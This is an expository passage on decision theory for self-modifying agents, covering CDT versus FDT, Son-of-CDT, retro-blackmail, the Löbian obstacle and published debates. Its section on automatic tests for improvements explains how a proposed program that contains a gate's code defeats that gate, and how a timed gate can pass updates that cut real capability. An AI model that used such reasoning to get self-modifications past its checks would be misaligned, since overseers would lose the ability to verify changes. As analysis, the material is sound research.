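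A series of changes can also leave an agent unable to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a program that fits curves to data and starts using more complicated curves whenever this improves its score. Without a limit, it will eventually be able to fit almost any data, and a good fit will be little evidence that it can predict new cases. They proved that such a learner keeps the standard guarantee of getting close to the best available hypothesis, given enough examples from any source, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of all the hypotheses its changes could make available. They recommend accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and stays under a cap on complexity.

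### When the world reads the program

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations depend on its actions in the world, not on which policy it has named. They call this assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if nothing outside the agent can access its internals. Tětek and colleagues assume the same, and the environment of a Gödel machine reacts to the machine's outputs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes that the assumption is also standard in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards.

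A predictor that reads the program breaks the assumption. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use a version of Newcomb's problem where the open box holds 5 and the closed box holds 10 or nothing. Suppose a realistic agent that wants only money meets these boxes in the model with named policies. At the first step, it names the policy that will choose between the boxes at the second. In between, the predictor reads that policy and fills the closed box if and only if the policy takes one box. If *p* is the chance that the closed box is full, the agent's options are worth:

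| Policy the agent names | Value if the world ignores the policy | Value if the predictor reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10*p* | 10 |
| Take both boxes | 10*p* + 5 | 5 |

If the agent believes that the world doesn't depend on its policy, it names the two-boxing policy and gets 5. If it knows about the predictor, it names the one-boxing policy and gets 10.

The stability theorem then fails. At the second step the closed box is full, and taking both boxes would bring 15. By the agent's original way of valuing actions, the choice its new policy prescribes is worse, even though naming that policy was the best action at the first step. The agent still has its original goal of getting money, but it has given up its rule of always taking the most valuable action available. Proving that an agent will keep its goals therefore does not prove that it will keep its decision theory.

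Such a predictor can also give an agent a reason to change its goals. In this model, choosing a new utility function is another way of choosing a new policy. If the agent could change only its utility function, it could earn the 10 by acquiring a strong enough desire to leave the open box alone, as MacIntosh proposed.

Bell and colleagues think that artificial agents will often meet environments of this kind. Driverless cars are careful, and human drivers who know this cut them off more often, so a car's journey times depend on its known policy as well as its actions on the day. They also show that a common kind of learning program, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, can settle only on a policy whose actions are best *given that policy*. If such a program keeps trying both actions in Newcomb's problem and settles on anything, it settles on two-boxing. This is because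 it compares the two actions while the predictor responds to its current policy, and taking both boxes always looks better by 5. It would have to compare whole policies to find a reason to one-box.

These models also need a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that self-modification may be impossible to define for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Perrier's *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) adds that a system might rewrite even the criteria for counting as the same system.

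### Trusting a successor as strong as oneself

Even if an agent's program affects the world only through the agent's actions, the agent may be unable to prove that changing the program is safe. Suppose it acts only when it can prove that an act will achieve its goal, and it is considering handing over to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It cannot check all the successor's proofs in advance, so it needs to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent cannot prove this even about the reasoning it already uses.

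The reason is a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Take any formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □*X* for "the system can prove *X*". Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box X \rightarrow X, \text{ then it proves } X$$

A system that proved □*X* → *X* for every statement *X* would therefore prove every statement, including that 0 = 1. So an agent with consistent axioms can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable, or that all the proofs of a successor with the same axioms are. It could prove this about a successor with suitably weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff discussed this problem in 2013 as the "Löbian obstacle".

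Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. People studying the machine may accept this assumption, but the machine cannot prove it from those axioms unless they are inconsistent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem once an agent can reason about itself, and proposes two logics that avoid it.

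The Löbian obstacle differs from the failures of self-recommendation that Meacham described. A CDT agent who expects to meet Newcomb's problem ranks another strategy above her own. An agent facing the Löbian obstacle may be unable to prove its own method sound even when it knows of no better one.

### Automatic tests for improvements

Developers often let an automatic test decide whether to accept a change to a program. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, call such a test a gate. A gate compares the current program with a proposed replacement and must always reach a decision. They proved that no computable gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

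In their proof, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. Suppose the current program scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. So the gate either accepts a program that scores no better than the current one or rejects one that scores higher. The replacement can do this because it contains the gate's program, much as the predictor had access to the agent's.

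The result also holds for a procedure that only has to find one improvement among the proposals when one exists. Randomizing the gate does not help if it must still be right with probability at least two thirds in every case. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop anyone from finding the replacement that defeats it, but such a replacement still exists. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a human.

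A gate on self-modification can easily block every bad change by rejecting all changes, or admit every improvement by accepting all of them, but doing both is harder. A Gödel machine accepts only changes it can prove are improvements, and Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements.

Both halves are possible together if time and the number of proposals are limited. Suppose the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and the gate checks a fixed number of proposals, each of which must also appear within a time limit. The gate can then run every proposal and will find an improvement if there is one among them. The replacement that defeated the unlimited gate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate and would exceed its own time limit.

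This guarantee covers only the timed score. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for any of them to count. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, it solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. Its timed score has risen from 0 to 5 and every update has passed the gate, but it can solve only half as many tasks as before. A longer time limit would have revealed the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with one.

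## What a causal decision theorist would turn itself into, 2009 to 2026

An agent that rewrites itself will usually keep its goals, but if other people can read its program it may give up its decision theory. By about 2009, contributors to the forum LessWrong were disputing whether a CDT agent in that position would turn into an FDT or UDT agent, which would do well in Newcomb's problem. One of them wrote that causal decision theorists do not turn themselves into timeless ones, meaning followers of an early version of FDT. Another could not see why, since a CDT agent can understand both theories and work out what it would earn under each, and so should switch if it would earn more under the timeless theory.

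A CDT agent would use CDT to choose its replacement, so it would see nothing to gain from changing its behavior in cases where the predictor had already acted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised timeless decision theory, illustrated this with an agent that rewrites itself at seven in the morning. Afterwards, it takes one box if the predictor examined its code after seven, and both boxes if the predictor examined it earlier. Forum authors call this replacement decision procedure Son-of-CDT.

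In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argues that a self-modifying CDT agent would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems, but he gives the agent only two options, to imitate the timeless agent or to stay as it is. Imitation gains the agent $979,000 with a predictor that has not yet examined it and costs it only $1,000 with one that has, so it would choose to imitate even if it expected 900 predictors of the second kind for every one of the first. If it could write any program it liked, it would imitate the timeless agent only with predictors that had not yet examined it.

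### Before the copying and after it

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) derive the successor's rule in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* from a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. As in Gauthier's argument above, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent treats the other program's choice as independent of its own. If *p* is the chance that the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is always better by 1, so both defect and each gets 1.

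Now suppose that the agent can rewrite itself, and that events happen in this order:

1. At *t* = 1, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. At *t* = 2, somebody copies it.
3. At *t* = 3, each of the two resulting agents has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. At *t* = 4, they play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

At *t* = 1, whatever the agent writes will end up in both players. Suppose it writes a program that cooperates with probability *x*, and that the two players will make their random choices separately. Each can then expect

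$$2x^2 + 3x(1-x) + (1-x)^2 = 1 + x$$

which is highest when *x* is 1. CDT therefore recommends a program that always cooperates with its copy.

If the agent misses this chance, CDT no longer recommends a rewrite at *t* = 3. A rewrite would now change only one of the players, so the agent again compares 2*p* with 2*p* + 1 and declines. The other agent does the same, and each gets 1. Soares and Fallenstein think this reasoning is mistaken because it considers an impossible case, in which only one of two identical programs rewrites itself. A causal decision theorist can agree that the two decisions will match and still say that neither causes the other.

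The agent wants the same things at *t* = 3 as it did at *t* = 1, but it holds different facts fixed when it imagines acting differently. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Under CDT this target drifts because the agent can affect less of the world as time passes. The agent at *t* = 1 can foresee that its later self will have a slightly different target, and it has the same kind of reason to prevent this as Omohundro's book-loving agent had to protect its love of books.

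The agent can prevent the drift with a single general rule. If it makes the switch at time *t*, its successor should from then on do whatever a causal calculation made at *t* would have rated best. The successor can apply this rule to problems that nobody had thought of when the agent wrote it. Yudkowsky expected an artificial agent to make the switch almost at once. He saw little point in studying how a machine would behave under CDT if it would stop using CDT within 50 milliseconds.

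Other contributors to the forum noticed that Yudkowsky's explanation simplifies the role of time. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Monday, and on Wednesday two infallible predictors each offer it a Newcomb's problem. One predictor uses a copy of the agent's program that it saved on Sunday, and the other reads the program on Tuesday. Both fill their closed boxes or leave them empty on Wednesday morning, after the rewrite.

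| Agent | Wins from the predictor with Sunday's program | Wins from the predictor with Tuesday's program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent that never changes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The first predictor can work out from Sunday's program what the agent will become on Monday, and that it will then take both boxes. Its prediction is as accurate as the second predictor's, but the switch on Monday did not cause it. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on an explanatory website, therefore describes a successor that acts as if it controlled everything that is both logically correlated with its acts and causally downstream of its own creation.

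One forum contributor argued that a CDT agent would choose a full FDT successor because the successor would win more in every Newcomb-like problem. In the contributor's example, an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would choose FDT because its successor could then make more of them. The contributor later spotted the mistake, which was to assume that launching the successor would change the prediction. That holds when the predictor reads the program on Tuesday, after the switch, but when it relies on a copy made on Sunday, an FDT successor would give up $1,000 without affecting the prediction.

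The rule also depends on other agents responding only to how the successor behaves. If someone paid large rewards to programs that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, a CDT agent might turn itself into such a program.

An EDT agent would also rewrite itself, but into something else. At *t* = 3 it would treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that its copy will cooperate too, so it has no trouble with the copying case. Soares and Fallenstein give it a different problem. An EDT agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and who can predict the agent perfectly, will demand $100 million in two cases: if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is one and the agent would refuse. Once the demand arrives, paying is good news, because it means there is no scandal, so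 the agent pays. Before any demand arrives, the agent can compare the expected costs of the two dispositions, in millions:

- a disposition to pay: 0.996 × $100 + 0.004 × $150 = $100.2
- a disposition to refuse: 0.004 × $150 = $0.6

EDT recommends becoming an agent that refuses. So both theories recommend a change, but their successors treat old correlations differently. Yudkowsky concludes that decision theories have several stable end points and an agent's starting theory affects which one it reaches.

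### Retro-blackmail

Someone with an old copy of an agent's program could use it to extort far more than the $999,000 lost to the predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case involving a wealthy artificial agent that trades on the stock market. A researcher has written a virus that would cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus does nothing for a day, and the agent can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher is honest, can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, and dislikes risk, so she will release the virus only if she is confident that the agent will pay.

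After the release, a CDT agent would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent learns about the scheme in time and knows that the researcher will read its *current* program, CDT recommends rewriting that program to refuse, because the researcher will then leave it alone.

In retro-blackmail, the blackmailer already has the agent's original code, but the agent can still rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows this and uses the original code to predict whether it will. She has no reason to blackmail an agent that she predicts would rewrite itself to refuse her demands.

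A CDT agent does not rewrite itself. It reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on the old code and not on anything it does now, so it treats the chance of a release as a fixed number *d*. Its expected losses, in millions of dollars, are then:

| | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Rewrite itself to refuse | 150*d* |
| Stay as it is and pay | 100*d* |

By this calculation the repair can only make things worse, and it costs the agent $50*d* million. If *d* is 1, the agent would even pay $49 million to prevent someone from repairing it, because it would then lose $149 million instead of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent could consistently believe that *d* is 1, because it expects the researcher to predict, correctly, that it will decline the repair. An agent that would have accepted the repair would have lost nothing.

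The agent is open to this kind of blackmail from the moment it starts running, even if it can rewrite itself before any researcher has seen its original code. It may still expect a future blackmailer to find that code and run it to see what it does. The agent regards that other instance's choices as separate from its own. If the other instance refuses to rewrite itself, the blackmail will come anyway, and the agent will be better off if it can pay.

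Soares and Fallenstein use the case to separate two ideas that UDT combines: choosing policies instead of single acts, and taking into account that identical algorithms give identical outputs. A version of CDT that chose policies would refuse to pay in the ordinary blackmail case, where the researcher reads the current program, but would still pay in retro-blackmail. The second idea leads an agent to see that the instance the researcher consults will decide about the repair exactly as the agent does. A CDT agent has reason to build a successor that chooses policies, but sees no gain in having it apply the second idea to anything that happened before the switch.

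### A new theory, or the old one with a date

Son-of-CDT looks like a follower of a new theory. When the predictor has read Tuesday's program, Son-of-CDT takes one box on Wednesday, which CDT forbids. It has to think, unlike the automaton Schwarz described, because it will meet problems that its parent never considered and must work out what its parent would have wanted. It will also notice logical correlations that CDT ignores. And it doesn't want to change back, whereas an agent that had only bound itself would.

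The other reading is that the agent still uses its old standard but applies it only from the moment of the switch. Every choice the successor makes is one that CDT ranked highest at that moment. Yudkowsky described the change this way. Under CDT, an agent's earlier and later selves disagree about what to do, and he observed that self-modification lets one of them win without removing the source of the disagreement.

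The successor's treatment of its own descendants supports the second reading. Arbital describes the moment when the CDT agent first wrote the new code as having "magical significance" for the successor, and any agents the successor later builds will use that same moment. An agent that had gone back to CDT would choose a new moment each time it rewrote itself, and an FDT agent would have no use for one. Suppose the CDT agent wrote the code at seven. The successor one-boxes if the predictor read its code at one minute past seven and two-boxes if the predictor read it at one minute to seven, although both predictions may be equally accurate. The only explanation is that the CDT agent could cause the first prediction and not the second, and someone who rejected CDT would have no reason to care about this difference.

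One could still defend the dated rule as a theory in its own right, since Meacham's cohesive decision theory also judges every act from a fixed starting point. But Meacham's preferred starting point, the credences an agent ought to have with no evidence, is less arbitrary than seven o'clock on a particular morning, which matters only because the agent happened to get access to its own code then.

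The successor has a new decision procedure, but the best justification for that procedure is still causal. Its behaviour towards anyone with an old copy of its program shows that it has not adopted FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares, and Demski in *Understanding Trust*, hold it against CDT that it recommends such a change, but this objection requires a further premise about what a correct theory must be like.

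### Whether the successor inherits the flaw

If a CDT agent would repair most of its own faults, people who build artificial agents might not need to worry about which decision theory to start with. Michael Cohen argued for this view in an exchange with Yudkowsky in 2018 and in a later essay. Cohen thinks that if the code that selects a machine's actions can affect the world only through those actions, the best code is a causal decision theorist. If the code can affect the world in other ways, for instance because someone reads it, the best code depends on which other agents exist and what they respond to. A CDT agent can investigate this itself, and if it finds that another program would do more good by the agent's own standards, it will shut itself down and run that program instead.

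Cohen sees nothing special about self-modification. An agent that "modifies itself" causes another agent to exist and then stops running, and it could just as well start the new agent on a different computer. On this view, Son-of-CDT is whatever program works best in the circumstances, so it varies with them. If some agents hold grudges against certain programs, the CDT agent will take that into account when choosing.

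Some readers objected that "works best" here means "has the best causal consequences". One had in mind cooperation with similar agents in distant parts of the universe, or in other universes, that no signal will ever reach. A CDT agent sees no reason to cooperate with them, and neither would any successor it built. If most of what is valuable lies in those places, the loss could be enormous. Cohen answered that nothing anyone does can improve such places, because people can change which algorithm a machine runs but not what a given algorithm outputs, which is a matter of mathematics. The objector agreed that nobody can change mathematics but said he would cooperate anyway. The argument had moved from successors back to the original disagreement between CDT and FDT.

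Yudkowsky's objection concerns agents that can interact. It uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Suppose a CDT agent makes the offer to an FDT agent known to reject anything below $9.99. (Yudkowsky refers to "logical decision theories", a family that includes FDT and UDT.) The CDT agent takes this policy as given, so it offers $9.99 and keeps one cent rather than get nothing.

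Cohen asked why the CDT agent could not replace itself with something harder to exploit before any such adversary existed. Yudkowsky replied that the agent would expect the adversary to ignore the attempt and demand $9.99 from whatever the agent had built. The agent sees no way for its choice of successor to influence this demand, so it builds a successor that gives in, and each generation passes the weakness to the next.

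Whether this works depends on what the adversary responds to. Suppose the CDT agent can build either a soft successor, which will offer as much as it has to, or a stubborn one, which never offers more than $5. An adversary that studies the successor would accept $5 from the stubborn one, because it would otherwise get nothing. If the CDT agent expects such an adversary, it will build the stubborn successor, since that successor's program will cause the adversary to settle for less. If the adversary will instead reject anything below $9.99 whatever the successor is like, the stubborn successor would earn nothing and the soft one a cent, so the CDT agent builds the soft one. In this version of the ultimatum game, which is a case of retro-blackmail, the adversary profits because it has correctly worked out from the CDT agent's own code that the agent would respond to a fixed demand by building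 a successor that gives in.

Cohen's main reply was that the adversary could not sensibly decide whom to treat in this way. It would have to identify the offspring of CDT agents, and he considered three definitions:

- If offspring are all the agents whose chance of existing was affected by some earlier CDT agent, then nearly everyone counts, because some human beings have been causal decision theorists. The adversary would have to exploit everyone.
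- If offspring are later agents with goals similar to those of an earlier CDT agent, then any machine with roughly human goals counts, whatever decision theory its builders give it.
- If offspring are agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, together with any agents that those made on purpose, then a machine counts as soon as one of its builders accepts CDT, once accepted it, or had a parent who did.

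Building an FDT agent would offer no protection under any of these definitions. Cohen thought it much more likely that competent agents do not behave this way.

Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm with properties as well defined as CDT's, and that it is just as easy to exploit. If so, the adversary doesn't need to know what built the agent it faces. Cohen was not persuaded, because he thought that what a CDT agent would build depends on which adversaries it expects to meet. If those adversaries would treat some kind of agent it could build fairly, he thought, it would build that kind.

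Cohen also accused Yudkowsky's side of breaking its own rule about fair problems. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* distinguishes fair problems from unfair ones. If someone hits CDT agents with a sledgehammer regardless of what they choose, the agents' injuries do not count against CDT. For FDT, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on how an agent is disposed to behave in some situation or other. By this test, it would be unfair to punish an agent for having a causal decision theorist among its ancestors, as Cohen says. But the adversary who exploits a soft successor is exploiting the parent's disposition to build successors that give in, which the test allows. Cohen's charge is right about a successor that would behave exactly like an FDT agent, but a CDT agent that expects a fixed demand would not build one.

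The adversary also needs to know a good deal about the successor's origins. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that a successor could hide its history, or leave the adversary unsure of it. In earlier discussions on LessWrong, one contributor had imagined alien machines that commit to starting a war unless any machine descended from a CDT agent hands over 99% of its resources. Asked how the aliens could know the machine's original code, the contributor suggested that a powerful enough intelligence might deduce the laws of physics and simulate the universe until someone wrote the code. Others doubted this, because quantum events appear to be random and because a simulation of the whole universe would not show the aliens which part of it they were in. A researcher who has kept a backup could attempt retro-blackmail without such a simulation.

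On practical questions Cohen and Yudkowsky were closer than this suggests. Yudkowsky thought people could probably use a CDT agent for a first, limited task if it considered only a narrow range of nearby matters and could not freely modify itself, but he thought it unsuitable for more ambitious projects. He also argued that builders should understand a more sophisticated theory than the one they use, so that they know what they are giving up. Cohen also argued, without appealing to offspring, that a sufficiently powerful first machine would prevent anyone from ever building a rival able to exploit it. He admitted that if his case rested on this argument alone, he would have conceded a good deal.

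Another worry is that the successor is hard to understand, because someone who builds a CDT agent has to predict both what it will turn into and how the successor will behave. One forum contributor replied that people who trust an agent's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself, and that people who don't trust its decisions already have a problem. This reply is reasonable if CDT agents make good decisions about replacement. Many people think they make a bad one in retro-blackmail, where an agent might pay $49 million to stay as it is.

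### Building twins and being a twin

A person who accepts CDT can have good reason to build agents that do not follow it. Suppose an engineer is about to build two identical machines that will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, and she wants both to do well. Her choice of program will cause the behaviour of both. Their payoffs will total 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, so under CDT she should give them a procedure that cooperates with a copy of itself, such as some version of FDT.

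Suppose instead that one of the machines follows CDT and is already switched on, with a twin in the next room and a chance to choose a new procedure. Its choice will affect only itself, so under CDT it should choose a procedure that defects. The engineer also accepts CDT and may know all the same facts, but reaches a different conclusion because the engineer's choice determines how both machines behave. The engineer is in the position of the agent at *t* = 1, and the machine is in the position of an agent at *t* = 3.

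A third person who cares about only one of the machines might be able to alter it after both exist. Under CDT, she should make it defect. Soares and Fallenstein agree, although they think a machine with the same chance to alter *itself* should cooperate. The outsider's change isn't matched by one in the other machine, but when a machine decides to change itself, its twin reasons the same way and reaches the same decision.

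Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, provides notation that makes it easier to keep these questions apart. Most formal treatments represent an agent's act, *A*, and the resulting utility, *U*. Sjölander adds a variable *D* for the decision theory that the agent follows and a variable *M* for the agent's own model of the world. If *U*(*a*) is the utility that would result from setting the act to *a*, CDT becomes the rule

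$$(D = \text{CDT},\ M = m) \;\Rightarrow\; A := \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; E(U(a); m)$$

In Newcomb's problem, changing *A* and leaving everything else alone has a different effect from changing *D*, because the theory an agent follows can influence the prediction as well as the act. Sjölander measures a theory's performance by imagining that everyone in a population has to follow it, perhaps because of education or public policy. This test is sensible for someone in the engineer's position, who decides what a whole group of agents will be like, but it doesn't settle what a single member of the group should do once the predictor has acted or the twin exists.

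Because of this difference, people who disagree about which acts are rational may still agree about what to build. A contributor to another forum discussion thought the rival standards don't differ much in what they recommend to someone designing an artificial agent. When nobody has yet examined or copied the machine, nearly all the predictions that matter lie in its future, and a causal decision theorist can give it a procedure that will do well in response to them. The standards would still differ if the engineer faced a Newcomb-like problem herself, either because somebody had already predicted which program she would write or because other engineers elsewhere were reasoning as she was.

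Cohen said that in the twin case he would defect against his twin, but would rather be someone who did not. He saw no way to become such a person without "lobotomizing" himself, since he could not stop asking why he should cooperate when his choice would not affect his twin's. He had once jumped off a small cliff into a lake by going before he had time to hesitate, and he thought he might be able to cooperate the same way. But he could not endorse doing so on reflection, because he would still believe that he had made the wrong choice.

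## Whether the correct theory must endorse itself, 2017 to 2021

Cohen would rather have been someone who cooperates with his twin, yet he thought cooperating would be a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory of rationality would not put anyone in that position, because they expect such a theory to endorse its own use. Under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT for future Newcomb-like problems but keep using it for any already under way. It may be a merit of CDT that people can discover its flaws by applying it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes it a poor candidate for the standard of rational choice.

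Some causal decision theorists see no flaw here. Yudkowsky and Soares report that James Joyce, whose well-known book defends CDT, agreed with Burgess in a 2015 conversation that this kind of inconsistency over time is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of action endorses. On its own, this is only a proposal about how to use a word, so its force depends largely on their reasons for it.

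Yudkowsky and Soares argue from Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to one-boxing if they had advance notice, and if binding oneself is rational, they argue, so is behaving as if one had done it. An EDT agent would also pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into the boxes, although it seems odd for a rational agent to pay to avoid learning something. They put most weight on followers of FDT ending up richer. They say that everyone, whatever theory they hold, should be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children for fear that the children would adopt the correct theory and do worse.

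FDT seems to pass its own test of self-endorsement. Suppose a blackmailer can start a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays her $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent who would refuse loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average, where *e* is the probability that the blackmailer wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. An agent who would pay loses $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing whenever *e* is below 0.1%, even after the agent has received the demand. It also recommends against switching temporarily to CDT in order to pay, because it counts agents who would make that switch as agents who pay, and they always receive the demand. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which FDT recommends its own replacement, though they have no formal definition of a fair problem.

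### Good people and bad acts

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, published the objections he had raised while refereeing the paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal. He holds the traditional view that people are sometimes better off irrational. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and she is certain that she will never be blackmailed again. According to FDT, she should refuse, because blackmailers usually leave alone people who refuse to pay. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant because she is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, so he examines the claim that followers of FDT do better.

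Whether followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT depends on which people one compares. Among those who have received the demand, followers of CDT lose $1 and followers of FDT are ruined. Over whole lives, followers of FDT may come out ahead because they receive fewer demands. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count this advantage, and says an engineer would consider it when choosing a rule for an agent. But the engineer's choice depends on the agent's surroundings. If somebody offers only bad options to FDT agents and good ones to CDT agents, she should not build an FDT agent.

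Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems to make a person's life worse. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. If he follows FDT, he will therefore have children. If he followed CDT, he would stay childless and be happier, and his decision would not affect his father's. Yudkowsky and Soares could hardly object that the case is unfair because the outcome depends on somebody else's choice, since that is also true of the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, which they count in favour of FDT.

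The engineer could instead build a CDT agent that cares about other people, or one so proud that it would rather ruin a blackmailer than pay. MacIntosh proposed something similar, and Schwarz would build such an agent for a world like ours. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise. He allows that purely selfish agents might live better lives with FDT, but he does not think this would make their refusals to pay rational.

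MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing a standard of rightness from a decision procedure. Much of what Yudkowsky and Soares write about earning more utility concerns which procedure would serve an agent best over her life. CDT and EDT are standards of rightness for acts, so MacAskill thinks it is a mistake to treat all three theories as rivals. He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, a parent would want her daughter to follow a different theory. Nobody can do the calculations any of these theories requires at every moment, so the best procedure for a human being is mostly a collection of rules of thumb.

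MacAskill's own proposal, global expected utility theory, applies one test to everything that people evaluate, including acts, characters, motives and rules. The right one of each kind maximizes expected utility. In the causal version, an act is judged by its effects and a character by the effects of having it. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma is then the right act. Being a cooperative person may still be right, if other people can tell what she is like or will hear how she has treated her partners. He would not call this "rational irrationality", as Parfit did, because no single thing is both rational and irrational when the character is rational and the act of cooperating is irrational.

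This lets a causal decision theorist agree with much of what draws people to FDT, but it does not give her the character of an FDT agent. Judging characters by their causal consequences leads to Son-of-CDT, which is indifferent to predictions already made.

### The missing premise

In November 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Rob Bensinger argued about this online. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also worked, had invited questions, and one reader asked why academic philosophers were so sceptical of the institute's decision theories. Garfinkel, who is sympathetic to CDT, thought the two groups were using its name for different things. He used two labels to keep them apart:

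- **R_CDT** is the claim that a decision is rational only if making it would cause the largest expected increase in value.
- **P_CDT** is the procedure of taking only the acts that R_CDT counts as rational.

A person can believe R_CDT and think it a bad idea to run P_CDT, or to build a machine that runs it. Garfinkel also described a rival standard, R_UDT. It counts an act as rational only if it is what the most valuable procedure, followed consistently over an agent's lifetime, would have chosen. (Bensinger and others often wrote "UDT" and "FDT" interchangeably. He explained in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that "FDT" originally meant, roughly, theories similar to UDT.)

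Bensinger, who also worked at the institute, replied that defenders of FDT had not overlooked this distinction. It was one of their main grounds for criticizing CDT, since anyone who follows CDT should want to stop. Garfinkel then wrote out what he took the criticism to be:

1. Agents who run P_CDT earn less expected utility in their lives than agents who run some other procedures.
2. Agents should run whichever procedure will earn them the most.
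3. So agents should not run P_CDT.
4. If agents should not run the procedure that matches a standard, that standard is not true.
5. So R_CDT is not true.

A believer in R_CDT can accept the first three lines. The fourth, which Garfinkel calls No Self-Effacement, is the premise needed to infer which standard is correct from which procedure gives better results. Kagan's dilemma showed the same gap in Gauthier's early argument. Garfinkel agreed that it counts a little against R_CDT that it recommends abandoning P_CDT, but he saw no contradiction in this. Many utilitarians think that people should not go around calculating utilities, and few philosophers think this refutes utilitarianism.

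The comparison with utilitarianism is only partly apt. One reason not to calculate utilities is that people are slow and make mistakes, whereas CDT recommends its own replacement even to an agent who reasons perfectly. But Garfinkel also mentioned that other people react badly to someone who calculates, so even a utilitarian who was perfect at arithmetic might have to give up calculating to keep her friends. This second reason is much closer to Newcomb's problem, where an agent also does worse because of how somebody else responds to her way of choosing.

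### Before and after seeing the bomb

Garfinkel set another principle against No Self-Effacement, which he called Don't Make Things Worse. Under this principle, a decision is not rational if it would definitely make things worse. MacAskill had defended a similar principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires someone who is certain of the outcome of each of her options to choose the best one. He had also devised a case in which FDT violates it.

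In his Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it had predicted she would go right. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from what she does.

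Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100, while under FDT she should take the left box and burn. If she values her life at *L* dollars, being someone who goes left costs her *L* divided by a trillion trillion on average, and being someone who goes right costs her $100. Being someone who goes left therefore costs less on average unless *L* is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

One of MacAskill's readers noticed that this depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, the real agent can follow the policy of going left when that box is empty and right when it contains a bomb. The predictor will then almost always leave the box empty, and if the predictor errs, the agent loses only $100. UDT recommends this policy too, so FDT has its alarming result only if the simulated agent saw a bomb.

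Garfinkel's version has a single transparent box and a prize. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box if it expects the agent to open it and a bomb if it expects her not to, and it errs once in a trillion cases. To avoid the same ambiguity, suppose that it predicts what she would do if she saw a bomb. She knows that she would walk away, but before the prediction she can take a pill that will make her open the box whatever it contains. Her prospects are then:

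- with the pill: almost exactly $1,000,000, minus a trillionth of *L*
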